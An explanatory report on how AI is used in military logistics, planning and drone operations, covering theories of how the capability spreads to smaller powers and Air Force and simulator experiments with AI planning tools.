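# AI in military logistics, planning and drone operations: the spread of the capability to smaller powers and the prospects for controlling it

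## What AI does in military logistics, planning and drone operations

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast what their units will need, to draft and compare plans, and to steer drones. AI here means software that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet an objective people have set, usually after learning from data. Most of it does work that supply clerks, staff officers, mechanics and pilots would otherwise do. Because software and know-how can be copied, a state with a modest budget may now get help that once required a large staff and an expensive arsenal.

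The defence analyst Bryan Clark writes in *Five Ways AI Is Leveling the Battlefield* that AI gives smaller militaries with technical skill an edge, "for good and ill". A smaller power is a state that cannot match the United States or China in money, forces or computing, such as Ukraine, Iran or Turkey. Armed groups are a separate case. Proliferation means the spread of a military capability to actors that lacked it, whether they buy it, copy it, learn it from others or develop it themselves.

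### Three kinds of software

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that people who debate military systems should mostly drop the word "AI", since a worry about one system often does not apply to another. They have a point, because logistics, planning and drone operations use very different kinds of software.

Optimisation software searches for the best arrangement within stated limits, for example which lorry should take which load when only two roads are open. It need not learn anything. The United States developed one such program, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, in the late 1980s to organise the transport of people and supplies (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, 2025). Developers train image recognition programs by showing them many labelled pictures until they can label new ones as "tank" or "lorry". Language models, such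 as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text and generate text, including computer code.

Militaries often chain different kinds of AI together. The American Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the company Palantir, has run mainly on image recognition. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official's estimate that image recognition raised the number of targets the system could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures measure only how many targets the system could process, not whether they were the right ones or worth hitting.

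### Logistics

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Logistics* (2023), which sets out doctrine for the American armed forces, describes logistics as planning, executing and assessing the movement and support of forces. The core functions of logistics include transport, supply, maintenance, engineering, contracting and medical care. Software helps most with tasks that mainly involve estimating a quantity or choosing among many arrangements.

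Demand forecasting is the clearest example of what AI does in military logistics. The US Defense Logistics Agency supplies most of the American forces' consumable goods, including clothing, fuel and spare parts. It manages about five million items, and Bella (2026) reports in *Transforming defense logistics planning* that 80% of them average zero orders a year, while 70% of the items in stock take suppliers more than six months to deliver. The agency therefore has to forecast demand well in advance, often for items that are rarely ordered. Its current statistical methods each use a single variable, such as past demand, whereas a machine-learning model can use many at once, including maintenance schedules, unit deployments and weather. The US Army's forecasting models use data on fuel use, ammunition expenditure, parts turnover and medical consumption, according to Walton College's *Predictive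 Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage*.

Better data may matter more than a better model. In Bella's example, army units order ten of a part every week, but the agency receives a single order for 130 each quarter. A forecaster who sees only the quarterly orders will mistake steady demand for sudden jumps and hold months of stock as insurance. This affects who benefits, because a smaller power can copy a forecasting algorithm but has to collect its own consumption records.

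Deciding where to put things is an optimisation problem. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, give the choice of which spare parts to send from which depot to which base as an example. Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, work through a related problem in simulation: where to station 20 military assets among five Pacific bases before anyone knows where an attack will fall. The simple rule is to fill the most valuable base first, then the next. Their alternative first marks down each base's value for the danger it faces:

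$$\hat{v}_\ell = \sum_s w_s\, v_\ell\, (1 - \tau_\ell^{(s)})$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the value of base $\ell$, $w_s$ is the weight the planner gives to scenario $s$, and $\tau_\ell^{(s)}$ is the threat to that base in that scenario, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios. A base worth 10 faces a threat of 0.6 in one and 0.2 in the other, so its adjusted value is 10 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 6. A base worth 8 faces a threat of 0.1 in both, so its adjusted value is 7.2 and the program fills it first. In the simulation, adjusting values this way improved the efficiency score by up to 19.8% when the scenarios carried information about which bases were in danger. The arithmetic is easy to copy, but the threat estimates come from intelligence, which smaller powers tend to have less of.

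Maintenance is the other major use. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports long delays, parts shortages and a lack of trained repair staff across American vehicles, ships and aircraft. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair histories to estimate when a part is close to failing, so that mechanics can replace it then instead of on a fixed schedule. Wood and colleagues point out that a failure that destroys an aircraft often destroys the data too, so the model learns least about the worst failures. Zhang and colleagues add that if failures are scattered over many depots and bases, each site has too few for an algorithm to learn from. A country with a small fleet probably has too few failures to begin with.

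The benefit of adding language models is less clear. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) finds them suited to answering questions and producing documents, but sees no obvious gain over existing inventory software. The evidence is thin, since it comes from asking Microsoft's Copilot about its own uses, and a language model could still be useful by operating the inventory software rather than replacing it.

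### Planning

A military staff begins planning with mission analysis, working out what the higher commander wants, what forces and time are available, and what the enemy might do. The staff then drafts several courses of action, which are candidate plans for which forces do what, when and where. Officers play each one through against the enemy's likely replies and compare the results. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes the orders. The staff considers logistics throughout, since a plan can fail if the tanks run out of fuel on the third day.

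Militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s. Programmers wrote the early systems by hand as decision trees, whereas newer ones learn from data. Wood and colleagues write that software can sift sensor feeds, intercepted messages and reports to build a picture of the situation, and can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. Clark expects the courses of action it drafts to be imperfect, but to give planners a head start and include options that a human staff would have missed.

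AI appeals to smaller powers because good staff officers take many years to train. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts. However, the evaluations covered weapons engineering and locating people from fragments of information, which are quite different from planning a campaign.

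Planning is also much harder to evaluate than supply. Logisticians can check a demand forecast against the orders that come in, but a plan is used once against one enemy, and nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have done. A ranked list of options may therefore look authoritative without anyone knowing whether the ranking is any good. Wood and colleagues worry about automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

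### Drone operations

Most of the drones discussed here are cheap. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera, usually into the target. A one-way attack drone, such as the Iranian Shahed, also flies into its target, but it is typically larger and flies much further. Many drones depend on a radio link or satellite navigation, which makes them vulnerable to electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio links, radar and satellite navigation). Much of the demand for AI in drones comes from the wish to operate them without a radio link or satellite navigation.

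Navigation software can estimate a drone's position from motion sensors or by matching camera images against stored images of the ground. Steckler notes that image matching works best for aircraft flying high, because plenty of satellite imagery is available for comparison. An FPV drone flying just above the treetops has no equivalent set of reference images.

Target recognition is image recognition on live video. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts its average range in combat at about 1 km, up from 300 metres. Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of the flight. If the link fails after the pilot has selected a target, the software keeps the drone on course towards it. American weapons have had versions of this for decades, as Steckler points out, but the price has fallen. The Ukrainian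 company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300 per drone.

In coordination, or swarming, groups of drones would share information and divide the work among themselves. It is the least mature of these functions. In January 2026 The Fourth Law's own chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated".

A drone with all of these aids is still not fully autonomous if a person chooses what it attacks. Most drones in service are of this kind.

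### Weights, chips and radio links

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. The leading American AI companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over a network, which lets them monitor customers and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file and cannot later take it back. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model and train it further on their own data, including military data.

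A drone's AI model can run on the drone itself or in a data centre. Onboard processing needs no radio link that an enemy could jam, but the chip adds weight, cost and power consumption. A data centre can run a far more capable model but depends on a radio link. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Even then, they might react too slowly. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms instead train small models on small datasets to run on cheap chips, often starting from free image-recognition software. The AI now spreading with drones is therefore mostly narrow and much less capable than the best-known systems.

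### Four propositions

The claim that AI helps smaller powers contains four separate claims, and people often offer evidence for one as though it settled the next:

1. Performance: AI improves how well a military supplies itself, plans or operates drones.
2. Access: smaller powers can obtain it.
3. Position: it improves their position relative to stronger opponents.
4. Control: controls cannot readily stop it.

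AI can improve without becoming available to more states. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) likens AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology, and sees two ways it could go. If the useful military applications grow out of civilian products, they should spread fast. If they come out of closed defence research, or need computing that only the richest can pay for, they will make strong states stronger. Some cases fall in between. Mishra and colleagues observe that smaller states can license models they could never build, but the licensor sets the terms of access.

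Access to AI does not necessarily improve a country's military position. The military balance is the relative ability of two sides to defeat or deter each other, so it also depends on what the opponent gains. If AI lets a smaller power deliver a fifth more supplies to the front but lets its enemy deliver two-fifths more, the smaller power is better supplied than before but weaker relative to its enemy. Horowitz gives the example of the machine gun, which helped the attacker when only one side had it but, together with barbed wire, helped produce the stalemate of the First World War when both sides did. CSIS reports that AI navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drone attacks that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is strong evidence that AI improved the drones' performance, but it does not show how much Russian drones have improved. Better performance does not always improve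 a stronger power's position either. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, but in Steckler's judgement this speed did not bring strategic success.

Finally, smaller powers might gain ground by means that others could take away. If the gain depends on one imported chip, the country that makes the chip has some leverage. GovAI finds that the most widely fielded chips for onboard autonomy are Jetsons from the American company Nvidia. "Readily" matters in the fourth proposition too, because a measure can slow a rival without stopping it. According to CSIS, an adversary can copy Ukrainian drone hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the onboard AI software much slower to reproduce. The control proposition could also be true of a technology that does not shift the balance between powers, but then it would hardly matter.

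How AI spreads and the prospects for controlling it may well differ between logistics, planning and drone operations. Buying, copying or banning a $300 guidance module is very different from doing the same with a national system for forecasting ammunition demand.

The four propositions do not establish whether the result is good or bad, which depends on who uses the tools and for what. Ukraine uses AI to hold off a larger invader with too few soldiers, and Russia uses much the same technology to attack it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian developers build on published Western and Chinese models, and that more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems come from companies headquartered in the United States. Most of these are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Fully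 AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone running on Nvidia technology, with no human guiding it, crashed in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian drones also carry Nvidia chips. Supply restrictions do not reliably fall on the aggressor either, as China's ban on selling key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine shows.

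## Theories of who gains when a military technology spreads

States that adopt the same military technology often gain very different amounts from it. Michael Horowitz's adoption capacity theory attributes the difference to whether a military can pay for an innovation and change how it works to use it well.

### Money and reorganisation

To assess a technology's financial demands, Horowitz asks in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* what the hardware costs per unit and whether the technology has commercial uses or only military ones. To assess its organisational demands, he asks whether adopting it would disrupt what the military regards as its main job or lower the standing of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. Expensive innovations tend to stay with rich states and extend their lead. Innovations that require a major reorganisation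 are more dangerous to the leading powers, because established militaries are often unwilling to reorganise.

His main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was also the world's best at battleship warfare, so it used carriers to launch planes that spotted targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield. Both were rising naval powers that could afford carriers, which makes the example less encouraging for smaller powers. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and by 2018 China was only starting to become competent after two decades of work.

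Railways are probably a better analogy for cheap software. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century. Prussia gained an advantage by being the first to combine them to move its forces quickly, but lost it when its rivals reorganised and did the same.

In Horowitz's two scenarios, AI spreads quickly if it comes from civilian products and slowly if it comes from closed or very expensive research. Both scenarios follow mainly from the part of the theory that deals with financial cost. Training an advanced model costs a great deal in computing hardware, but running the finished model costs far less. If a developer publishes the weights, a smaller power can avoid the cost of training. Otherwise it has to train its own model, buy access to one or steal one.

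Some uses of AI require a military to reorganise far more than others. Horowitz writes in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that a military can add software that helps people detect missile launches without changing much else, but that replacing a small fleet of F-35 fighters with swarms of cheap drones, each swarm under one pilot, would drastically change an air force. He expects established powers to consolidate their lead when a technology only helps militaries do their existing work better. By this reasoning, software that forecasts demand for spare parts should spread widely and shift the balance of power very little.

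He expected software for managing a whole battle to spread more slowly, since it had few civilian equivalents and militaries would have to pay for secret research. That now looks partly wrong, because the language model that the Pentagon added to its Maven system is a commercial product. Anyone with access to such a model can ask it for a plan, though the plan may not be good.

In this account, wealthy countries with few people stand to benefit most. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018) gives Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea as examples. An algorithm that helps an airline schedule maintenance, for instance, could do the same for their air forces. Ukraine and Iran are much poorer, and the argument that they gain from AI depends more on cheap weapons.

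### Precise mass

Horowitz's later idea of precise mass deals with those weapons. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) defines it as the high-volume use of cheap, increasingly autonomous systems with accurate guidance. Militaries once had to choose between accuracy and numbers. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) reports that fewer than 20% of bombs in the Second World War fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. The accurate weapons that came later were too expensive to buy in bulk.

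For decades the United States had a near-monopoly on precise long-range strikes. A rival needed satellites or aircraft to find targets, guided munitions to hit them, and planes or submarines to carry the munitions, and most of these were very expensive. It also needed skilled people and a doctrine for using them all together. Horowitz and Schwartz compiled data on eight technologies, from cruise missiles to satellites, and found a strong American lead from the late 1980s onwards.

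The parts then became cheap. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, US Army colonel Davis (2025) reports that a satellite navigation receiver costs 0.13% of what it did in 1980. He also calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile buys more than 130 FPV drones. If only one drone in ten succeeds, that price still buys 13 successes. The calculation leaves out the cost of pilots, but the drones would keep their advantage even if they cost considerably more. Defending against cheap weapons can also be expensive. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that a Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 and an advanced Patriot interceptor about $4 million.

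Precise mass lowers the financial barrier for everyone, including armed groups and the strongest states. The United States copied the Shahed to make its own one-way attack drone, LUCAS, and first used it against Iran in 2026. Rich states can afford both cheap and expensive weapons, and Horowitz and Schwartz also expect the two to complement each other, since drones can't attack a submarine that nobody can find.

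The theory of precise mass is only partly about AI. Cheap electronics, satellite navigation and commercial manufacturing explain much of the rise of precise mass, so a cheap drone's success does not by itself show that AI helped. Some analysts deny that drones have revolutionised war at all.

### Electricity and submarines

Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), reply directly to Horowitz. They agree that AI is plausibly a general-purpose technology, which they define as one with uses across many sectors, great scope for improvement, and benefits that depend on changes in related technologies. But they deny that such technologies necessarily narrow the gap between militaries. In their account, a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many applications and also raises the output of the factories that supply them, but both effects take decades. Militaries that can draw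 on civilian engineers, companies and infrastructure gain the most.

Their evidence is the electrification of warfare. Armies and navies slowly adopted searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns, rather than the electric rays of destruction that writers around 1900 expected. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

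When the First World War began, Britain had a strong electrical industry, while Russia's was weak and had no leading domestic companies. The Russian military had tried to make up for this by training scientists, paying for research and subsidising manufacturers. It became good enough at electric mines that Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to learn from it, but it could not spread electricity through its forces. Russian industry relied on foreign transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make its own when the war cut off imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones.

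Poverty or conservative officers could also explain why Russia fell behind in electricity, so Ding and Dafoe look at its record with submarines, which appeared in the same period but had very few nonmilitary uses. Russia came much closer to keeping up here. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. Its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there in total. Russia could manage submarines, which needed a small group of specialists, but not electrification, which needed electricians everywhere.

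The comparison covers one technology and two countries, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. It also does not fully rule out poverty as an explanation. A poor state can build 18 submarines by concentrating its resources, but it cannot equip millions of soldiers that way.

The theory implies that a state without a broad industrial and skills base may acquire AI drones fairly easily, as Russia did with submarines, but will struggle to get AI into its supply depots, repair shops, communications and headquarters. A small team can buy a guidance module and fit it to a drone, but putting software into hundreds of units takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt models to each job. Ding and Dafoe think a wide base of such engineers matters more than star researchers. Many smaller powers lack the technology industries from which Israel and South Korea can recruit them.

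Open-weight models weaken the analogy with electricity in 1914, because a military can download a finished model from abroad. This makes a weak domestic AI industry less of a handicap. Someone still has to adapt the model, though, and imported chips can stop arriving, just as imported electrical transformers did.

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not appear until around the 2050s. They count from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, and their estimate relies heavily on one precedent. They note some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner, and AI has improved very quickly since they wrote. However fast the models improve, armies would still need retraining.

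Horowitz and Ding and Dafoe disagree less than they seem to, because Horowitz mostly asks how soon a second country gets a particular application, while Ding and Dafoe ask how thoroughly a military absorbs the whole technology. In Ding and Dafoe's view, a military that had bought a single dynamo had not adopted electricity. A smaller power could therefore catch up quickly in AI-guided drones while falling further behind in every other use of AI.

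### Lanchester's square law

Neither theory offers a way to calculate what a gain in performance is worth against a larger opponent. Frederick Lanchester worked one out around the time of the First World War. Suppose that side A has $A$ units, each destroying enemy units at a rate $a$, and side B has $B$ units, each destroying them at a rate $b$. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

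$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

The quantities $aA^2$ and $bB^2$ both fall at the rate $2abAB$, so the difference between them stays constant. The sides are evenly matched when $aA^2 = bB^2$. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers matter more than effectiveness because a bigger force both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

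If 1,000 units fight 500, all with an effectiveness of 1, the larger side's strength is 1 × 1,000² = 1,000,000 and the smaller side's is 1 × 500² = 250,000, a ratio of four to one. If they fight to the end, the larger side destroys the smaller and has about 866 units left (the square root of 750,000). The smaller side needs four times the effectiveness to be equal, since 4 × 500² = 1,000,000. An AI tool that doubles the smaller side's effectiveness still leaves it with half its opponent's strength.

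If both sides get the tool, each becomes twice as effective. Their strengths are then 2 × 1,000² = 2,000,000 and 2 × 500² = 500,000, which is still four to one. The larger side still finishes with 866 units, and the only difference is that the fight takes half as long.

Doubling the smaller side from 500 units to 1,000 helps it as much as quadrupling its effectiveness, which is one reason cheap drones might matter more than sophisticated ones. If both sides double their numbers, the ratio again stays at four to one. If each side instead adds 1,000 drones, and a drone counts as one unit, the ratio falls to about 1.8 to one (2,000² against 1,500²). However, a richer opponent would have little reason to add only 1,000.

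The law assumes that every unit can find and hit any enemy unit, that the units on each side are alike, and that nobody retreats, hides, runs out of ammunition or receives reinforcements. It also assumes aimed fire. If gunners shoot blindly into an area, a force's strength no longer depends on the square of its numbers, and a force half the size of its enemy needs only twice the effectiveness to match it.

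Davis argues that another assumption, that fire is continuous, fails for drones. Rifles and artillery do small amounts of damage steadily, whereas missiles and drones come in salvos. The defender can shoot some of them down, and each one that gets through does a lot of damage at once.

The American naval officer Wayne Hughes wrote equations for missile salvos. In their simplest form, the number of hits equals the missiles fired minus the missiles the defender can intercept. Suppose ten ships face five, and every ship carries four missiles, can shoot down three and sinks after one hit. The five ships fire 20 missiles at a fleet that can stop 30, so none hit. The ten ships fire 40 at a fleet that can stop 15, and sink all five.

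If every ship in both fleets carries twice as many missiles, the five ships fire 40 and ten get through. That is enough to sink the entire larger fleet if the five fire first and spread their fire evenly. The same improvement on both sides gives the weaker fleet a chance of winning outright, which cannot happen under Lanchester's law. Either fleet can win by firing first, so the weaker side has gained parity, but of a rather dangerous kind.

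Davis thinks both models apply on today's battlefield. Troops who bunch together within reach of enemy drones get killed, so the salvo model's case for dispersal holds there. Taking a position still requires concentrating soldiers for a short time, and Lanchester's law holds during that time. He also expects any advantage to be brief, because the two sides in Ukraine have often adapted to each other's innovations in under 12 weeks. A military that reorganises quickly would repeatedly have a new tool to itself for a short time.

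### Why the richest military adopts slowly

If reorganisation is the hard part, the difficulty should be clearest in militaries with plenty of money. American defence appropriations were about $1 trillion in 2026, yet the US military fielded only 16,000 unmanned aircraft that year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*. Horowitz and Schwartz put Ukraine's production capacity at four million drones a year. Most Ukrainian drones are small and disposable, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a lack of money is clearly not holding the United States back.

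There is a similar gap in software. According to CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, Ukrainian volunteers can field useful military AI software in weeks, while many parts of the US Department of Defense (DOD) struggle to do so despite having far more time and resources. The author interviewed dozens of people, including some who had supported Ukraine, and told DefenseScoop (*It's about the DOD*, 2023) that the Ukrainian military's speed was the first thing that surprised him.

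Steckler gives a much fuller explanation in his August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, which uses autonomous drones as its case. He drew on his own service as an army aviation officer and on interviews with American officials and officers, Ukrainian soldiers, company executives and academics. This method is good at showing how a programme goes wrong from the inside, but it cannot show how often that happens, because he chose cases to illustrate the barriers. He also did not examine a smaller military in the same depth.

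He sorts the barriers into eight groups, draws comparisons with Ukraine, and judges what a total war would change for the United States. The right-hand column below extends those comparisons and judgements to a smaller state under serious threat.

| Barrier | Example from the United States | A smaller state under serious threat |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models for small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Shares it |
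| Culture | The army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, after units had started leaving the drones behind | Partly escapes it, though Ukrainian leaders also resisted FPV drones at first |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and delivered hundreds | Largely escapes it |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Largely escapes it |
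| Industry | High wages and limits on Chinese parts make drones far more expensive | Builds more cheaply, but depends on imported parts |
| Testing | The Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew in 2013 and did not enter operations until 2019 | Escapes it for cheap drones, much less so for expensive systems |
| Integration | Units received Replicator drones without new doctrine for using them | Shares it |
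| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited an hour for clearance to fire | Shares it for as long as commanders answer for each strike |

The Shadow drone programme is the best evidence here for Horowitz's organisational claim. In Iraq in 2006 an American aviation brigade teamed drones with Apaches. According to Steckler, the colonel who commanded the brigade said that this raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The army then spent years treating drones as an accessory for helicopter pilots, much as the Royal Navy had treated carriers as an accessory for battleships. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. The army still named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persevering with the pairing. Maven, which speeds up work that targeting staffs were already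 doing, has gone much further into daily use, as the theory predicts.

But the threat a state faces may matter more than its size. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since cut this to as little as two weeks. When equipment fails, a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "we simply stop using it". Russia, the larger side in the same war, also builds millions of unmanned systems a year. A small state at peace may well have a slow procurement office, politicians who protect local factories and officers attached to their fighter jets. The United States can also move fast. LUCAS went from contract to combat in under a year, and its manufacturer may have as few as 15 employees.

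Urgency does not remove every barrier. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the available autonomous systems, and soldiers say a new FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Users also have to trust the software. During the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, an American warship captain delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* likewise treats integrating AI, rather than inventing it, as the main challenge for the US Air Force. Smaller states face the same challenge with fewer trained people.

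### What evidence could refute the theories

Adoption capacity theory would be weakened if militaries with enough money and little attachment to older weapons reorganised no faster than the United States, or if military AI derived from civilian products stayed with one or two countries for many years. Ukraine's speed does not settle the first point, because Ukraine is both smaller than its opponent and fighting for survival, and either could explain it. Smaller militaries at peace would be a better test.

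Precise mass favours weaker states only while attacking is cheaper than defending and many countries can manufacture in volume. Large numbers of cheap interceptors would remove the attacker's cost advantage. If drone production came to depend on a few giant manufacturing countries, above all China, precise mass would favour those countries instead.

Ding and Dafoe's account predicts that states with a narrow industrial base will adopt AI unevenly, with good AI drones alongside old-fashioned supply, maintenance and communications. It would count strongly against the account if a state with a weak civilian technology sector used borrowed models to spread AI through all of these areas, or if AI broadly transformed militaries well before the 2050s. One successful drone would not count against it, because a state with a narrow industrial base can still build a good weapon, as Russia did with its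 submarines.

Lanchester's law predicts that if two forces of a given size adopt a tool that helps both equally, the ratio of their losses will stay roughly the same. A lasting change in the ratio would mean that either one side benefited more from the tool or the fighting resembles an exchange of salvos. Distinguishing these explanations requires reliable loss figures for both sides from before and after the tool arrived, which armies at war rarely publish.

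## Experiments on AI as a military planner

Armies at war rarely publish the data needed to test these theories, but researchers can try out planning tools in peacetime. They can't observe whether a plan would win in combat, so they ask experts whether it would work, run it in a simulator, or compare the model's choices with people's.

### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force runs two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force divides the work of commanding a battle into 52 choices, and each of the 2025 sprints focused on one part of that work. Software companies write a tool for the task during the sprint. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, work through a simulated battle so that the Air Force can compare their results with the software's.

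DASH-2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing weapons for targets already identified. One target may call for two aircraft with different weapons, a third to gather intelligence, and a data link, so finding a good combination by hand is slow. Major General Robert Claude, a senior officer on the project, told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from this that the software was 400 times faster, taking 0.8 seconds per plan against 320 for staff. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the software was only 16 times faster. The two officers were presumably timing different things.

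Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, but thought developers with more than two weeks could remove many of the errors.

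Henley's press release for the Air Force, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive and described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". This is compatible with what the general said, since people make mistakes too, but Henley doesn't give the human error rate. She reports that one tool's recommendations were 70% valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

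Error rates matter more when software produces many options. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, each problem would have 90 bad options. The tools rank their suggestions, so nobody has to read all 300, but someone still has to check the top-ranked ones for errors, such as choosing a missile whose sensor can't see through cloud.

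DASH-3, in September 2025, was more ambitious, requiring American, Canadian and British personnel to produce whole courses of action, including routes, timing and supporting aircraft. The problems ranged from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled naval vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that only 48% of their options were viable. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the options from the best of the six companies' tools were viable.

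In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gives several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan for sea, space and cyberspace. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified approximations of the data and networks they normally work with. They received the same briefing of about 20 pages as the software, and often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97% tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

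The 48% therefore reflects people overloaded with unfamiliar material, while the 97% reflects software working on data that engineers had already prepared. The software's figure is also inflated because it comes from the best of six tools, chosen afterwards. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but Henley gives no figures for the other tools.

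The comparison may still be relevant to smaller powers. A military with few officers trained to combine air, naval and cyber forces could be in much the same position as the DASH-3 participants. But it would need engineers to prepare its data, and it might lack those too.

Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan. If software handled all 13 and had an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, only about 67% of its plans would be free of errors (0.97^13), unless someone caught the mistakes along the way. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

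In a May 2026 sprint, the Air Force linked three functions: recommending what to do about a target, choosing the weapons, and adding the support they need. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes a captain whose team could use the tool to do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund refers only to "initial trends", because the analysis was still under way. The Air Force ran another sprint in July 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no comparison of speed or accuracy with unaided staff.

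### Plans tested in simulators

*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory, was an early military planner built on a language model. Goecks put excerpts from military doctrine and a description of the mission, in words and images, into the model's prompt. The model drafted courses of action within seconds and revised them when the commander asked for changes. Goecks tested the plans in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II, against an expert human and against programs that learn by trial and error. COA-GPT is now mainly of historical interest because language models have improved so much since.

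Researchers can repeat a mission thousands of times in a simulator to measure how often a planner breaks rules that a commander regards as absolute. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues did this for airstrikes. Three of the team work at Istanbul Technical University and the fourth at Stanford. Their rules were that crewed aircraft had to survive, keep a reserve of fuel and stay out of closed airspace. They trained each of their learning programs on 8,000 missions in the wargame simulator Command: Modern Operations. The program that learned only to maximise its mission score broke a rule in 44% of its test missions. Another program could choose only plans that a separate risk model had approved, and it broke a rule in an estimated 5% of missions or fewer in every scenario.

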